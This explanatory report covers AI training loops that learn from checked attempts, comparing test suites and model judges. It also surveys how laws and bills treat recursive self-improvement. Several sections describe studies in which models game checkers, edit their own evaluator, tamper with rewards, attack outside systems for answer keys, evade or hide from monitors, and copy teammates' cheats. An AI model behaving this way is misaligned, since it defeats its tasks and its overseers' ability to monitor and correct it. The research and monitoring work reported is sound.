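Developers also build training tasks from material similar to these benchmarks. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes repairs to one training set, SWE-Gym. The researchers used two families of language models to search for wrong patches that passed the existing tests, then turned the patches they found into 493 new tests for 143 tasks. When two people checked 15 of the patches that the models had labelled wrong, one agreed with 10 of the labels and the other with 12. Improving an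 external verifier can therefore depend on model judgment, which is sometimes wrong.

### Which way different checkers err

Gupta and Joshi compile error rates for many kinds of checker. Programs that compare a final answer with a key rarely accept wrong answers but often reject right ones written in an unexpected form, such as 0.5 for 1/2. Test suites written by people accept wrong answers more often. Tests that models wrote for code repairs were faulty 61.9% of the time and rejected even the developers' fix.

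| Checker and material | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based answer checker, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% |
| Model judge, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% |
| Weak model judge, medical rubrics | 10.3% | 6.8% |
| Weak model judge, science rubrics | 19.8% | 4.4% |
| Learned reward model, deliberately corrupted answers | 2.0% | 39.2% |

Only the first two rows compare checkers on the same material. The last row is a warning against treating all model judgment as lenient.

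To see what such errors do to training, let ρ⁺ be the share of wrong answers that a checker accepts and ρ⁻ the share of right answers that it rejects. A right answer then earns 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one earns ρ⁺, so the advantage of being right is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

On MATH-500, J is about 0.90 for the rule-based checker and 0.50 for the model judge. A theory that Gupta and Joshi cite predicts that learning speed would be proportional to J if the errors were random. A model trained with the judge would then learn a little over half as fast as one trained with the checker, but it would still improve. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the questions, which lowers J to 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without the errors, but Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed 30%.

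### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

In practice, checkers' errors are often not random, and Gupta and Joshi conclude that the pattern of errors matters more than their rate. They describe an experiment by Egashira, Vero and colleagues, who built a checker that wrongly accepted any answer containing a particular word. The model trained with it ended at 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% when trained with a correct checker. When the word triggered acceptance only half the time, the model didn't learn to use it.

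Whether a model gains by cheating depends on how much reward it could get by answering honestly. If passing the check earns 1, a trick that works half the time earns 0.5 on average. A model that solves 60% of its problems would do better by answering honestly, but one that solves 10% would do far better with the trick. Harder tasks therefore make cheating more attractive, even if the checker stays the same. Consistent verdicts, usually a strength of external verifiers, become a drawback here because a model that finds a gap can exploit it every time.

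Models have exploited both model judges and external checkers. Given responses with almost no content, judges accepted between 6% (OpenAI's o1) and 81% (Llama-3-70B) of them on average. In a training experiment with another judge, 5 of 10 runs collapsed, and most of the wrongly accepted answers were empty. An external checker for logic puzzles tested only whether a proposed rule gave the right labels, so models learned to list the cases one by one instead of finding the rule. One model did this on up to 74% of the hard tasks. Another model, which could alter its own evaluator, did so in nearly every attempt, and its real success rate fell to 1.2%.

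Some gaps do little damage because the model never learns to use them. In one 800-step run, weak programming tests raised the measured reward by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on separate problems by only 0.2. Counting wrong acceptances before training doesn't show whether a gap will do little damage or ruin the run. Even a low rate of wrong acceptances can matter on hard problems, where wrong answers can make up most of what a checker accepts, as the earlier arithmetic showed.

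### When the pass rate hides the damage

In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team trained a coding model with tests as the reward. They had already removed some obvious ways to cheat, but the model still found shortcuts, such as looking up the published fix. They then repeated the training with a monitor that read the model's commands, file edits and network use, and penalised suspicious behaviour. The table gives average results on three versions of SWE-bench, in percent of attempts.

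| Training | Passed without a flagged shortcut | Passed with a flagged shortcut | Total passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests only | 40.2 | 28.6 | 68.8 |
| Tests and monitor | 60.5 | 0.6 | 61.1 |

A developer who looked only at the total would choose the first model, although it solved far fewer problems legitimately. The 0.6% figure is probably too low, because the same monitor measured the shortcuts and supplied the penalties for them. The model may have learned shortcuts that the monitor missed, although the researchers reviewed new attempts during training and updated the monitor.

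*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a related danger. Training a model with rewards from a monitor that reads its written reasoning can teach the model to hide its intentions while it continues to cheat.

### How cheating on tasks affects other behaviour

In November 2025, Anthropic published a study by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues that tested whether models that learn to reward hack, or cheat, in production-like coding environments also misbehave in other situations. Rogero reports that learning to reward hack drastically increased deception, interference with monitors and sabotage of safety research. A gap in a coding check can therefore affect behaviour that has little to do with code.

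Further training on human preferences removed the misbehaviour from casual conversations but not from more complex tasks. "Inoculation prompting", in which developers tell the model during training that reward hacking is allowed, worked better. Without this instruction, training rewards the model for behaviour it has learned to treat as breaking the rules, which can make it disobedient in other situations. This is less likely when the model has been told the shortcut is allowed. Researchers don't fully understand why the method works, and later work found gaps in the protection. MacDiarmid and colleagues recommend inoculation prompting as one defence among several. It doesn't repair the check, so the model can still earn rewards without doing the task.

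Telling a model not to cheat once it is working on a task may achieve much less. In a 2025 METR test that Rogero reproduces, the rate of reward hacking was 80% both with the original instructions and with an added request not to cheat.

Anthropic later ran a larger experiment, which Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) describe in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*. They trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 production environments they knew were open to reward hacking. In simulations, the trained model attacked outside computer systems to obtain an answer key, tampered with its own reward and tried to evade monitoring. Before this training, the model never made unauthorised attacks. Where there was no obvious grader to satisfy, the trained model appeared well behaved, and the researchers found no sabotage of research, unlike in the 2025 study.

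The experiment deliberately used faulty environments, so it shows what can happen when developers do little to prevent reward hacking. It doesn't show how often ordinary training has this effect. In a separate assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment this severe, and that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance. The company is again trying to fix or remove environments that reward misbehaviour.

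### Cheating that spreads between agents

Cheating can also spread without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid preregistered the design and main analysis of each experiment. The agents used released models whose parameters didn't change.

Each agent received a programming problem in which one test required a wrong answer, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade agents from writing code just to pass that test, but they could submit correct code or report the fault. In some experiments, agents could also read their teammates' earlier submissions, which an automatic check had marked as accepted or rejected.

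When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Among those who saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% did, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. Part of the effect came from being told what the check would accept. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Most experiments used a single OpenAI model, and behavior differed greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

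Vaid then placed agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours. Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Some of this difference may come from the problems themselves, since all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. The experiments that changed only the shared record are better evidence that seeing cheating makes agents more likely to cheat.

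The effect was mostly limited to the same conversation, where 70% of agents cheated on a new problem after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 32% of those that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Training a model on the accepted submissions could make the effect last longer, but Vaid leaves open whether it would.

### Comparing external verifiers with model judges

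For mathematics problems with short answers, the evidence favours external verifiers. Besides the error rates on MATH-500, Gupta and Joshi report that Huang, Zeng and colleagues directly compared a rule-based checker with a model judge in training. The rule-based checker lowered the final accuracy somewhat by rejecting right answers. With a judge trained for the task, the model learned to fool the judge, and the reward diverged from the true accuracy after about 450 steps.

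The comparison is less clear for code, because a judge can notice things that tests miss. In one of Vaid's experiments, a model reviewed the submissions and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, all of which the automatic tests could have accepted. Cheating still spread to 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat. Nobody was training a model to get past this reviewer, and high accuracy on existing answers is a poor guide to how a checker will hold up in training. One reward model that resisted deliberate attacks still failed when researchers trained against it.

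Combining a judge with evidence from running the program may work better than using either alone. *The Verification Horizon* compares judges that look at a web page's code or screenshots with one that sees what happens when a program clicks and types on the page. Models trained with the code or screenshot judges learned to write longer and longer code to raise their scores. When the judge saw the interactions instead, code length stayed stable and test scores were higher. The judge was still a model, but the model being trained had less control over the evidence.

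None of these studies trains the same coding model once against tests and once against a model judge, then has people assess both results without relying on either checker. The Qwen Team's main coding experiment compares tests with and without a monitor. Qi, Wright and colleagues compare a model before and after training on faulty environments, so their experiment can't show whether fooling a test suite leads to worse behaviour elsewhere than fooling a judge. To make the same comparison for essays and other open-ended work, researchers would first need an external verifier that covers what readers care about.

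## What rules and proposals on AI improving AI say about checked training data

The European Union's AI Act already applies to some of these training loops, and it measures them by the computing they use. Once the training of a general-purpose model has taken more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". Its provider must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Under Recital 111, an explanatory passage in the Act, the total includes computing meant to make the model more capable before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning". The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models, which set out how it reads the Act but don't bind the courts, also count the computing used to generate synthetic data.

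A rough calculation gives an idea of how much a loop can add. Xiaomi's run produced about 25,000 attempts per step at roughly 100,000 tokens each, or 2.5 billion tokens. Suppose a model uses 20 billion parameters for every token. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six, so one step needs

(2 + 6) × 20 billion × 2.5 billion = 4 × 10^20 operations

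A thousand such steps need 4 × 10^23 operations, or 4% of the threshold. The real figure would be higher because relating each token to earlier ones takes extra computing in long texts.

The checker's verdicts don't change this total. If one attempt in eight passes, the computing used on the other seven still counts, because the recital makes no deduction for rejected or externally checked data. The kind of checker could matter slightly, though. Unit tests usually take little computing, whereas a model judge has to process every attempt. If the grader's computing counts as part of the method, a loop with a model judge reaches the threshold a little sooner than the same loop with tests. Preparing the problems can take even more computing. For AlphaProof, translating problems into Lean took more than the reinforcement learning did, and the translations were themselves synthetic data.

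The count stops at deployment, and the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so a loop used only for a company's internal experiments may not be covered. Under the guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of the result only if the modification used more than a third of the computing that trained the original model. An outside company could therefore run a fairly large loop on an open model without taking on the provider's duties.

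California's SB 53, also in force, requires developers of frontier models to publish safety information. Its threshold is 10^26 computing operations, including those used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The law does not distinguish rewards from a test suite from rewards from a model.

### Code that people wrote and systems that training found

*A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan for preventing superintelligence for at least 20 years, addresses the loops more directly by including "No AIs improving other AIs" among its safety conditions. It makes recommendations to policymakers and has no legal force.

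In an online discussion of the plan, a reader argued that this condition would be too unpopular to implement or, if softened, too weak to be useful. The reader also thought it addressed few dangers that the other conditions didn't already cover. The plan's drafters replied that they had limited the condition to "found systems", meaning AI systems "found via mathematical optimization" rather than written by people. In their view, this exempts most harmless software and affects only "a very small subset of all AI activities". A commenter then asked whether the definition would cover nearly all useful AI systems today, including ChatGPT, since their parameters are found by gradient descent, the standard optimisation method. If so, the commenter wrote, the condition was "still fairly onerous".

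The objection is right about the definition, which fits every language model described so far. But the condition restricts only the use of found systems to improve AI, which doesn't include using ChatGPT to draft a letter. The burden falls on developers, and it is heavy because reinforcement learning on a model's own attempts is now a normal part of building a reasoning model. The drafters' "very small subset" is plausible as a share of everything people do with AI, but misleading as a share of the methods for making frontier models.

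Using an external verifier does not affect whether this trigger applies. The three tests for the second-largest value and Lean's kernel are hand-written code, but the model that writes the ten programs is a found system. Training on the two programs that pass therefore uses a found system's output to improve a found system, regardless of what checked the programs. A developer could reply that the updated model is the same AI, not an "other" one. That reading would let a company avoid the condition by having each model train only itself, which the drafters are unlikely to have wanted.

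The same wording could cover older, less controversial methods. The learned reward model in preference training is a found system that helps improve another, even when people supplied every comparison. AlphaZero's network is also a found system, and it improves by playing chess against itself. A policymaker who wanted to exempt either method would have to say so explicitly.

Another reader doubted that monitoring large data centres could easily block progress in algorithms. The experiments with majority votes and random rewards illustrate the problem, since most used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer.

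### Research into better training methods

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that campaigns against building superintelligence, has drafted an international treaty that no state has adopted. Article VIII would restrict several categories of research. The first is improvements to the methods for creating frontier models "that would improve model capabilities or the efficiency of AI development". The others are decentralised training and training suited to consumer hardware, AI paradigms beyond machine learning, better manufacturing of AI chips, and better chip designs.

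A division of the treaty's agency would classify each restricted activity as "Controlled" or "Banned". States would have to monitor controlled research and make it available to the division for review. They would have to prohibit banned research and could not fund, host, teach or publish it.

Article VIII doesn't clearly cover a developer who runs a known loop without changing it, because that is production rather than research. It does cover work to improve the loop, including its checker. For example, JURY-RL's proof check and fallback improved on plain majority voting, and a similar improvement on frontier models would clearly fall within the first category.

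Work on preventing reward hacking might fall within it too. The Qwen Team's monitor was both a safety measure and a better way to train a coding model, so a regulator could classify it as either. The draft leaves such cases to the agency's division, which may interpret the categories and move the boundary between controlled and banned research. The division could therefore exempt externally checked training in a later ruling, without a new treaty. Congress loosened US nuclear law in a comparable way in 1954, when it allowed private companies to receive some restricted data so that a civilian industry could develop.

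### Bans and caps on recursive self-improvement

Several American proposals of 2026 use the term "recursive self-improvement". Representative Ro Khanna's planned Human Control Over AI Act would ban it until federal safeguards exist and an agency approves the activity. The published account is based only on a summary that Khanna shared with CNBC, whose report Stan (2026) relays in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. According to Stan, the ban covers models that recursively self-improve and models that change their core objectives, containment or shutdown controls "on their own".

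The summary, as reported, doesn't define recursive self-improvement, and whether the ban would cover a synthetic-data loop depends on that definition. If any repeated training on a model's own outputs counts, the ban would stop most current reinforcement learning at the leading companies. It wouldn't cover ordinary runs if the model must also start and direct the process, because engineers choose the tasks, the checker and the stopping point. The second part of the ban requires the model to act by itself, so a developer who updates a model against unit tests wouldn't trigger it. A model that tampers with its own reward, as Anthropic's experimental model did in simulations, comes closer to triggering it.

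Even a loop that the ban did not cover would need permission, because the new agency would license the training and deployment of frontier models. Independent auditors inside each company would report to the agency. Khanna drew on talks with safety organisations, including MIRI and METR.

On 18 November, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, recommended a state power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement. The power would need legislation. Newsroom America, in *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026), gives the definition of recursive self-improvement as a scenario in which a model "can design its own successor without human input".

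Read literally, that definition excludes the ten-attempt loop, because a programmer wrote the three tests and a test is human input. It would also exclude a loop that relied on an answer key or a simulator that people built. If a model also wrote the tasks and the tests, as the agents did in AutoDataBench, less human input would remain, but people would still have written the instructions and started the run. The literal definition would therefore exclude almost everything, so a workable cap would have to specify how much human input is enough and at which stage.

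On 7 December, California State Senator Josh Becker introduced the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, with Attorney General Rob Bonta as a sponsor. CBS News, in *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*, compares its provisions to "speed limits". According to Focal News, in *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill would limit the share of computing power that the largest developers can use for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. Developers would also have to wait before using a new model internally to train others. The state's emergency services office would adjust the cap and the waiting period every quarter, and independent evaluators would verify monthly reports on computing. Becker expects the bill to apply to the five companies moving fastest.

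A cap on a share of computing requires a decision about which computing belongs in it. Suppose a company spends its computing as follows.

| Use | Share of computing |
|---|---|
| Training on text that people wrote | 40% |
| Reinforcement learning on the model's own checked attempts | 30% |
| Experiments that AI agents design and run | 5% |
| Serving customers | 25% |

If only the agents' experiments count as recursive self-improvement, the share is 5%, well under a cap of 20%. If the checked attempts count as well, the share is 35%, and the company must cut its reinforcement learning by half to meet the cap. Both results are the same whether tests or a model checked the attempts.

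If the waiting period applied after every update, reinforcement learning would be impossible, so "new model" presumably has to mean a finished version. On that reading, a developer who wanted to use a brand-new model as a judge would have to wait, while one who used unit tests could start at once, provided that the new model didn't write the training attempts either. This advantage would be a side effect of the delay, and a developer who used an older model as the judge, as DeepSeek did for R1's helpfulness score, would have it too.

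On the same day, KTVU reported in *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) on a legislative package that would place a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. The definition of self-improving AI would matter even more under a moratorium than under a cap, because a company can't comply with a moratorium by shifting some of its computing to other work.

### Capability tests and monitoring

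A legislator can regulate a model's capabilities instead of defining self-improvement. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar take this approach in a bill to ban artificial superintelligence. The full text was not yet available when Sanders first announced the bill, according to Axios in *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that lawmakers unveiled the legislation on 23 September, and that it would make the ban permanent and create a Cabinet-level department to enforce it.

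The official summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines a system as superintelligent if its capabilities "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across a broad range" of tasks, or if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Companies that tried to evade the ban would face dissolution, which the summary calls the "corporate death penalty", and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison.

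Neither test depends on how a model acquired its abilities. AlphaZero would count as harmless after any number of rounds of self-play, because it is superhuman only at board games. A model with broad superhuman abilities would be illegal even if its developer had trained it entirely on human-written text.

Training loops also matter under the first test, because it covers a system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" such capabilities. A model below the threshold might cross it after a short training run against a good test suite, so the regulator would have to judge what training could bring out of a model as well as what it can already do. That would be hard, since Shao and colleagues found that the same training helped some models far more than others, and that changing the prompt alone could raise a score considerably.

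The summary also provides for a pause in "advanced AI development" until the new agency has rules and a review process. The pause would stop the most advanced loops regardless of what checks their training data, though the summary doesn't define "advanced".

The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would monitor automated AI development but impose no restrictions. Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, introduced it in 2026 in response to a July statement by more than 1,300 employees of AI companies, who had asked the government to support tools for pacing such development. *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a press release from Whitesides's office, summarizes the main provisions. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, would track how well AI systems research and develop later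 models on their own, and would test this ability directly in its evaluations before a model's release. Under its testing agreements with developers, it could also request their internal figures, including "estimates and methodologies for work completed without human review".

A unit test that a programmer wrote would count as human input under California's phrase "without human input." But if the test accepts a program that nobody reads, that program would still count as work done "without human review," the monitoring bill's phrase. Under that bill, replacing human graders with an external verifier, even an excellent one, could therefore raise a developer's reported level of automation.

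The reported figure would also depend on the unit of work. R1-Zero made far too many attempts for people to read, so nearly all the work went without human review if each attempt counts as a unit. But people did most of the work if the units are decisions about the run, such as when to allow longer answers. Two companies with the same training process could therefore report very different numbers, so evaluators would need both the estimates and the methodologies mentioned in the press release.

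### Where routine development ends

Government and policy researchers have tried to distinguish ordinary use of AI in development from recursive self-improvement. The *Technical primer*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) on 30 November, uses "AI R&D automation" for the growing delegation of research work to AI, in which agents write code and run experiments while people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue. It defines recursive self-improvement as the full automation of that process, "whereby no human intervention is needed".

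By this standard, Xiaomi's run was not recursive self-improvement, because people chose the tasks and designed the rewards. That is compatible with the company's description of the run as a path towards recursive self-improvement. AISI, however, treats the difference as a matter of degree, with each generation shaping the next more as AI systems do more of the work. An automatic checker removes one point where people would otherwise intervene, but people may still choose the checker and decide what to do with the trained model.

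*When AI Builds AI* (2026), a report on an expert workshop held by CSET, a policy research group at Georgetown University, defines "AI R&D automation" more broadly, as any use of AI that accelerates work on improving AI capabilities. A model that writes its own training data would normally count, with or without an external verifier, and so would a programmer's coding assistant. This breadth suits a report meant to improve measurement, but a ban based on the same definition would cover most of the industry.

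The workshop's participants disagreed about how far automation will go, and some observers see the use of AI in research as an ordinary extension of existing software tools. CSET reports that current evidence, including benchmarks, is not enough to track the trend, and that outsiders depend almost entirely on what companies choose to release. A rule based on the share of research that is automated would therefore need reporting requirements to be enforceable.

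Jackson, in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, distinguishes routine AI development from "true recursive self-improvement" and asks which configurations call for stronger safeguards. Answering that means assessing how the whole system is arranged, including the checker. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, has begun a project on the boundary between the two kinds of development with a grant of $875,000. When it announced the project, it acknowledged that nobody has yet agreed on the signals that should trigger closer monitoring.

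### No exemption for externally checked data

None of the wording discussed here exempts training data because an external verifier accepted it. *A Narrow Path* excludes hand-written code from its definition, which leaves out the test suite but not the model trained on the suite's results. The phrase "without human input" in California's recommendations comes closest to an exemption. It would exempt a training loop because people took part, even if their tests were unreliable, but would not exempt one because it used a perfect proof checker that an AI system had built.

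For most of the American proposals, these conclusions are based on summaries and press accounts. A definition or exception in a bill's full text could change them, especially for the measures that mention recursive self-improvement.

| Text | Legal status | Trigger | Does the source of the training signal matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the 2025 guidelines | Law; the guidelines are not binding | More than 10^25 operations in training, including synthetic data generation | No, though a model judge may add to the count |
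| California's SB 53 | Law | More than 10^26 operations, including reinforcement learning | No |
| *A Narrow Path* | Policy proposal | A "found system" improving another AI | No |
| MIRI draft treaty, Article VIII | Draft that no state has adopted | Research that improves methods for creating frontier models | No, but the agency could revise the categories |
| Human Control Over AI Act (Khanna) | Planned bill; press account of a summary | Recursive self-improvement, or a model changing its own objectives or controls | Not mentioned |
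| Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act | Introduced in Congress; press release | None for a ban; federal evaluators measure automated AI research | Not mentioned, but automatic checks may count as work without human review |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders and Casar) | Bill unveiled; official summary | Broad capabilities at or above human level, or the ability to disempower humanity | No |
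| California governor's recommendations | Recommendations; press account | A model designing its successor "without human input" | Possibly, if tests written by people count as input |
| Keeping Human Control of AI Act (Becker) | Introduced in California; press accounts | Share of computing used for recursive self-improvement, and use of new models to train others | Not mentioned, but the wait could delay new model judges |

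## Whether an external check should exempt a training loop from restrictions

None of the laws and bills exempts a training loop because an external verifier checked its data, but a legislator could add such an exemption. The rough case for one below combines points that researchers have made separately, though none of them proposes the exemption.

1. People fix the standard before training begins, so the model can't change what counts as success.
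2. Outsiders can audit the standard by reading the tests or rerunning the checker.
3. The model's gains stay close to what the checker measures.
4. A ban with no exemption would also stop harmless narrow systems, such as a program that learns Go by playing itself.
5. Rules on AI improving AI should therefore exempt training loops that use an external verifier.

The argument relies on a distinction in Chen and colleagues' survey. In "bounded self-refinement", a system improves against a fixed external evaluator. In "open-ended" recursive self-improvement, the system also changes the criteria or mechanism of improvement, and nothing outside it stays fixed. They describe bounded loops as convergent and possible to evaluate, and nearly all the papers they cover study such loops. A legislator could restrict only open-ended loops, which would exempt most loops with an external verifier.

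"Bounded" describes the evaluator, however, and implies no particular limit on the model's ability. AlphaZero trained under the fixed rules of chess and still became far better than any person. A bounded loop can also be one step in a larger process that isn't bounded. AlphaEvolve's searches, for example, helped Google speed up matrix multiplication and simplify the circuits of its AI chips. Each search had a fixed target, but faster chips help train better models, which can then run better searches.

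### How well the premises hold up

So far, people have mostly set the standard in advance. According to *Veritas* (2026), the agents that now rewrite their own code all rely on a verifier that existed before the loop started, such as a benchmark's unit tests. This may change, because the same paper presents a system in which models write verifiers for new tasks.

Even a standard that never changes doesn't guarantee real improvement. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) studies an automatic gate that accepts or rejects updates to a program, and proves that no gate that always reaches a decision can accept every real improvement and reject everything else. The proof constructs an update that runs the gate on itself, then works badly if accepted and well if rejected, so either decision is wrong. Developers can avoid this problem by limiting the running time and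 the number of proposed updates, since a computer can then try them all. But this guarantees improvement only in the score within those limits, and the paper constructs a series of updates that each raise this score while lowering true performance.

For example, suppose a program handles 900 of 1,000 possible inputs correctly. The tests cover 100 of those inputs, and the program passes 80. Each update fixes one tested input and breaks two untested ones. After 20 updates, the program passes all 100 tests but handles only 880 inputs correctly. The theorem proves that this can happen, but not that it is common. In most of the successful runs described earlier, the tested and true scores rose together for a long time.

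The premise that external verifiers are easier to audit is stronger. Anyone can read the rules of Go, and a mathematician can check whether a formal statement matches the intended theorem. Reading a sample of AlphaProof's 80 million statements is enough to estimate how many are wrong. A model judge is much harder to audit because its standard is spread across its parameters. But auditing a verifier covers only what it accepts, and a regulator also needs to know what the model has learned to do. Chen and colleagues found almost no technical work on how a developer could show that a loop is not improving a system past a given threshold. Easier auditing is a good reason to prefer external verifiers, but it does little to justify exempting the models trained against them from examination.

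Evidence is mixed on whether a model's gains stay close to what the check measures. Tan and colleagues describe what most self-improvement loops achieve as "restricted, benchmark-bound capability". They also compared six pairs of tests, each with one test of knowledge and one of practical work, and found that the practical scores were 35 to 83 points lower. Five of the six pairs combine scores from different systems, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But a narrow check can also have wide effects, some of them unwanted. The models in Absolute Zero trained only on programming problems and improved on mathematics, and Anthropic found in experiments that learning to cheat on coding checks can lead to sabotage elsewhere.

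A broad ban would catch harmless systems. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) classes automated tuning of training settings and automated searches for better network designs as existing weak forms of recursive improvement. A ban could also stop safety work. *ReSI* (2026) runs a recursive loop meant to make an AI system safer and passes every update through a fixed gate. But legislators could protect such systems by exempting narrow tasks or small gains. Exempting loops that use external verifiers would protect them too, but it would also exempt every general-purpose coding model trained on unit tests.

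### Three arguments against an exemption

The objections below are also reconstructions, although some of the bills discussed earlier put the first into practice by regulating what a model can do.

If a rule exists because very capable models are dangerous, it shouldn't matter how a model became capable. A model that can break into a power company's computers puts the company in the same danger whether it learned from unit tests or from a model judge. A defender of the exemption can fairly reply that regulators can't measure every ability, so they have to use indirect evidence, including the training signal. But that evidence doesn't always favour the externally checked model. A good verifier makes it more likely that the model's skills are real, which is reassuring in a medical assistant but worrying in a system for attacking computers.

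A second objection to an exemption is that the model proposes everything the verifier selects. The three tests in the first section contained no program, so a developer who credits the improvement to the tests ignores where the solutions came from. This is a fair correction, but it proves little about risk. AlphaZero also proposed every move it learned from, so if proposing the material were enough to justify restrictions, they would have to cover a Go program too.

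The most practical objection is that developers could qualify any loop for the exemption by adding a trivial external check. Suppose a model writes 1,000 programs. A compiler, which tests only whether a program is well formed, accepts 990, and a model judge then picks the best 100 for training. The loop qualifies because the compiler is an external verifier, but the judge does nearly all the selecting. By the measure used in the section on information, the compiler contributes log2(1,000/990), or about 0.01 bits per selected program, and the judge contributes log2(990/100), or about 3.3 bits.

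If a law required the external verifier to do most of the selecting, a developer could comply by using a strict check that has nothing to do with quality. For example, rejecting every program with an odd number of characters would remove about half the programs and contribute a full bit of selection. A better law would require the developer to repeat part of the training without the verifier, as in the experiments described earlier, and report how much of the gain disappears. This would be expensive for large models, and the result might not hold for the full run.

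### How a reliable check could add to the danger

An external verifier might even be a reason for stricter rules. The argument for this has three steps, which different researchers support separately and this report combines.

Training loops without an external check tend to degrade. The long self-rewarded runs described earlier usually collapsed, whereas DeepSeek-R1-Zero kept improving when its outputs were checked against answer keys and code tests. A good verifier therefore removes a limit that would otherwise stop the improvement.

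That limit is not a dependable safety measure, though, because developers can stop a run at its peak and release the model. Ye and colleagues also kept majority-vote training stable through ten passes over their data. A rule that favoured ungrounded loops because they fail would also encourage developers to use worse checks, which would make their models less reliable in ordinary use.

A model that learns only by imitating people has few examples of work better than the best human work, but a verifier can recognise a better answer that nobody has written yet. Zenil and colleagues point out that in self-play, formal proof and program optimisation, the share of human-written material can approach zero without cutting the loop off from correction. Chen and colleagues report that automated searches already outperform human experts where a program can score the results. The best reply to this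 concern is that the danger of superhuman skill depends on the task. A world-class Go program threatens nobody, and the census by Tan and colleagues found hardly any loops in fields where checking requires instruments or expert judgement.

Code and mathematics, where external checks work best, are also central to AI research, which makes the argument hard to dismiss. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) note in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen expected AI systems to become good at programming first and then gradually take over AI research. One described a model that is really good at coding as "almost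 already very good at ML R&D". The sample probably leans towards researchers who take the idea seriously, because 157 of the 182 invited did not take part and some invitations went to people who had written papers on self-improvement.

Some direct evidence comes from A-Evolve-Training, a system that Chen and colleagues describe. Over several weeks and four rounds, it ran the later stages of training for a 30-billion-parameter model without a person in the loop. It proposed changes to the data and the training method, launched runs and selected what to keep. Its final score on a public leaderboard was 0.86, compared with 0.87 for the best human entry. During the run, its internal score reached record highs while the external score stayed flat, and the system responded by treating a high internal score as a warning. An external measure therefore helped an AI system do AI research well, as this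 argument would predict.

People had chosen that system's goal and the range of changes it could try. Fifteen of the researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed distinguished between carrying out research and having good ideas for it, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. There is no quick way to test whether a research question is worth months of work. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a modest test of the same boundary. An ordinary commercial AI system did the whole job from a single request to train as large a language model as it could, but the result was poor because the system had little computing power. Grounded training seems to speed up the parts of AI research that a program can check. How much this speeds up AI research overall depends on the parts a program can't check and on access to hardware.

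### A proposal to restrict feedback

Worley (2024) makes a broader argument that would count against external verifiers in the LessWrong post *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*. Worley uses "closed loop" in the control engineering sense, to mean a system whose outputs affect its later inputs. A machine that makes paperclips to a fixed plan is open-loop, but it would be closed-loop if it counted the paperclips and adjusted itself to make more. Worley argues that open-loop AI is safer because somebody else has to improve it, which gives people a chance to apply their judgement. Worley suggests a moratorium on autonomous systems with no human in the loop, especially AI used to improve itself or to train other AI.

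Under this proposal, a unit test makes an unattended training loop more suspect, because the test provides the feedback that lets the model improve. Worley guesses that such a moratorium would make people "perhaps" 20% safer, but gives no calculation.

Worley lists several weaknesses. Two open-loop systems can form a closed loop when someone connects them, and a closed-loop system can appear to be open-loop until it is too late to control. A system with a person in the loop can also become dangerous. A commenter adds that factories have used closed-loop control with neural networks since the mid-1990s and that self-driving cars and advanced heating systems work in similar ways, so a moratorium on all of these would be absurd.

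The commenter also said that engineers manage the risk by setting hard limits on how far and how fast a controller may change a setting. This suggests a narrower version of the proposal, which would limit how much a training loop may change a model before people test it again, whatever kind of checker the loop uses. Another reader objected that the proposal achieves safety by crippling AI. Worley accepted this and replied that most AI safety policies do the same.

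### A reward for seizing disk space

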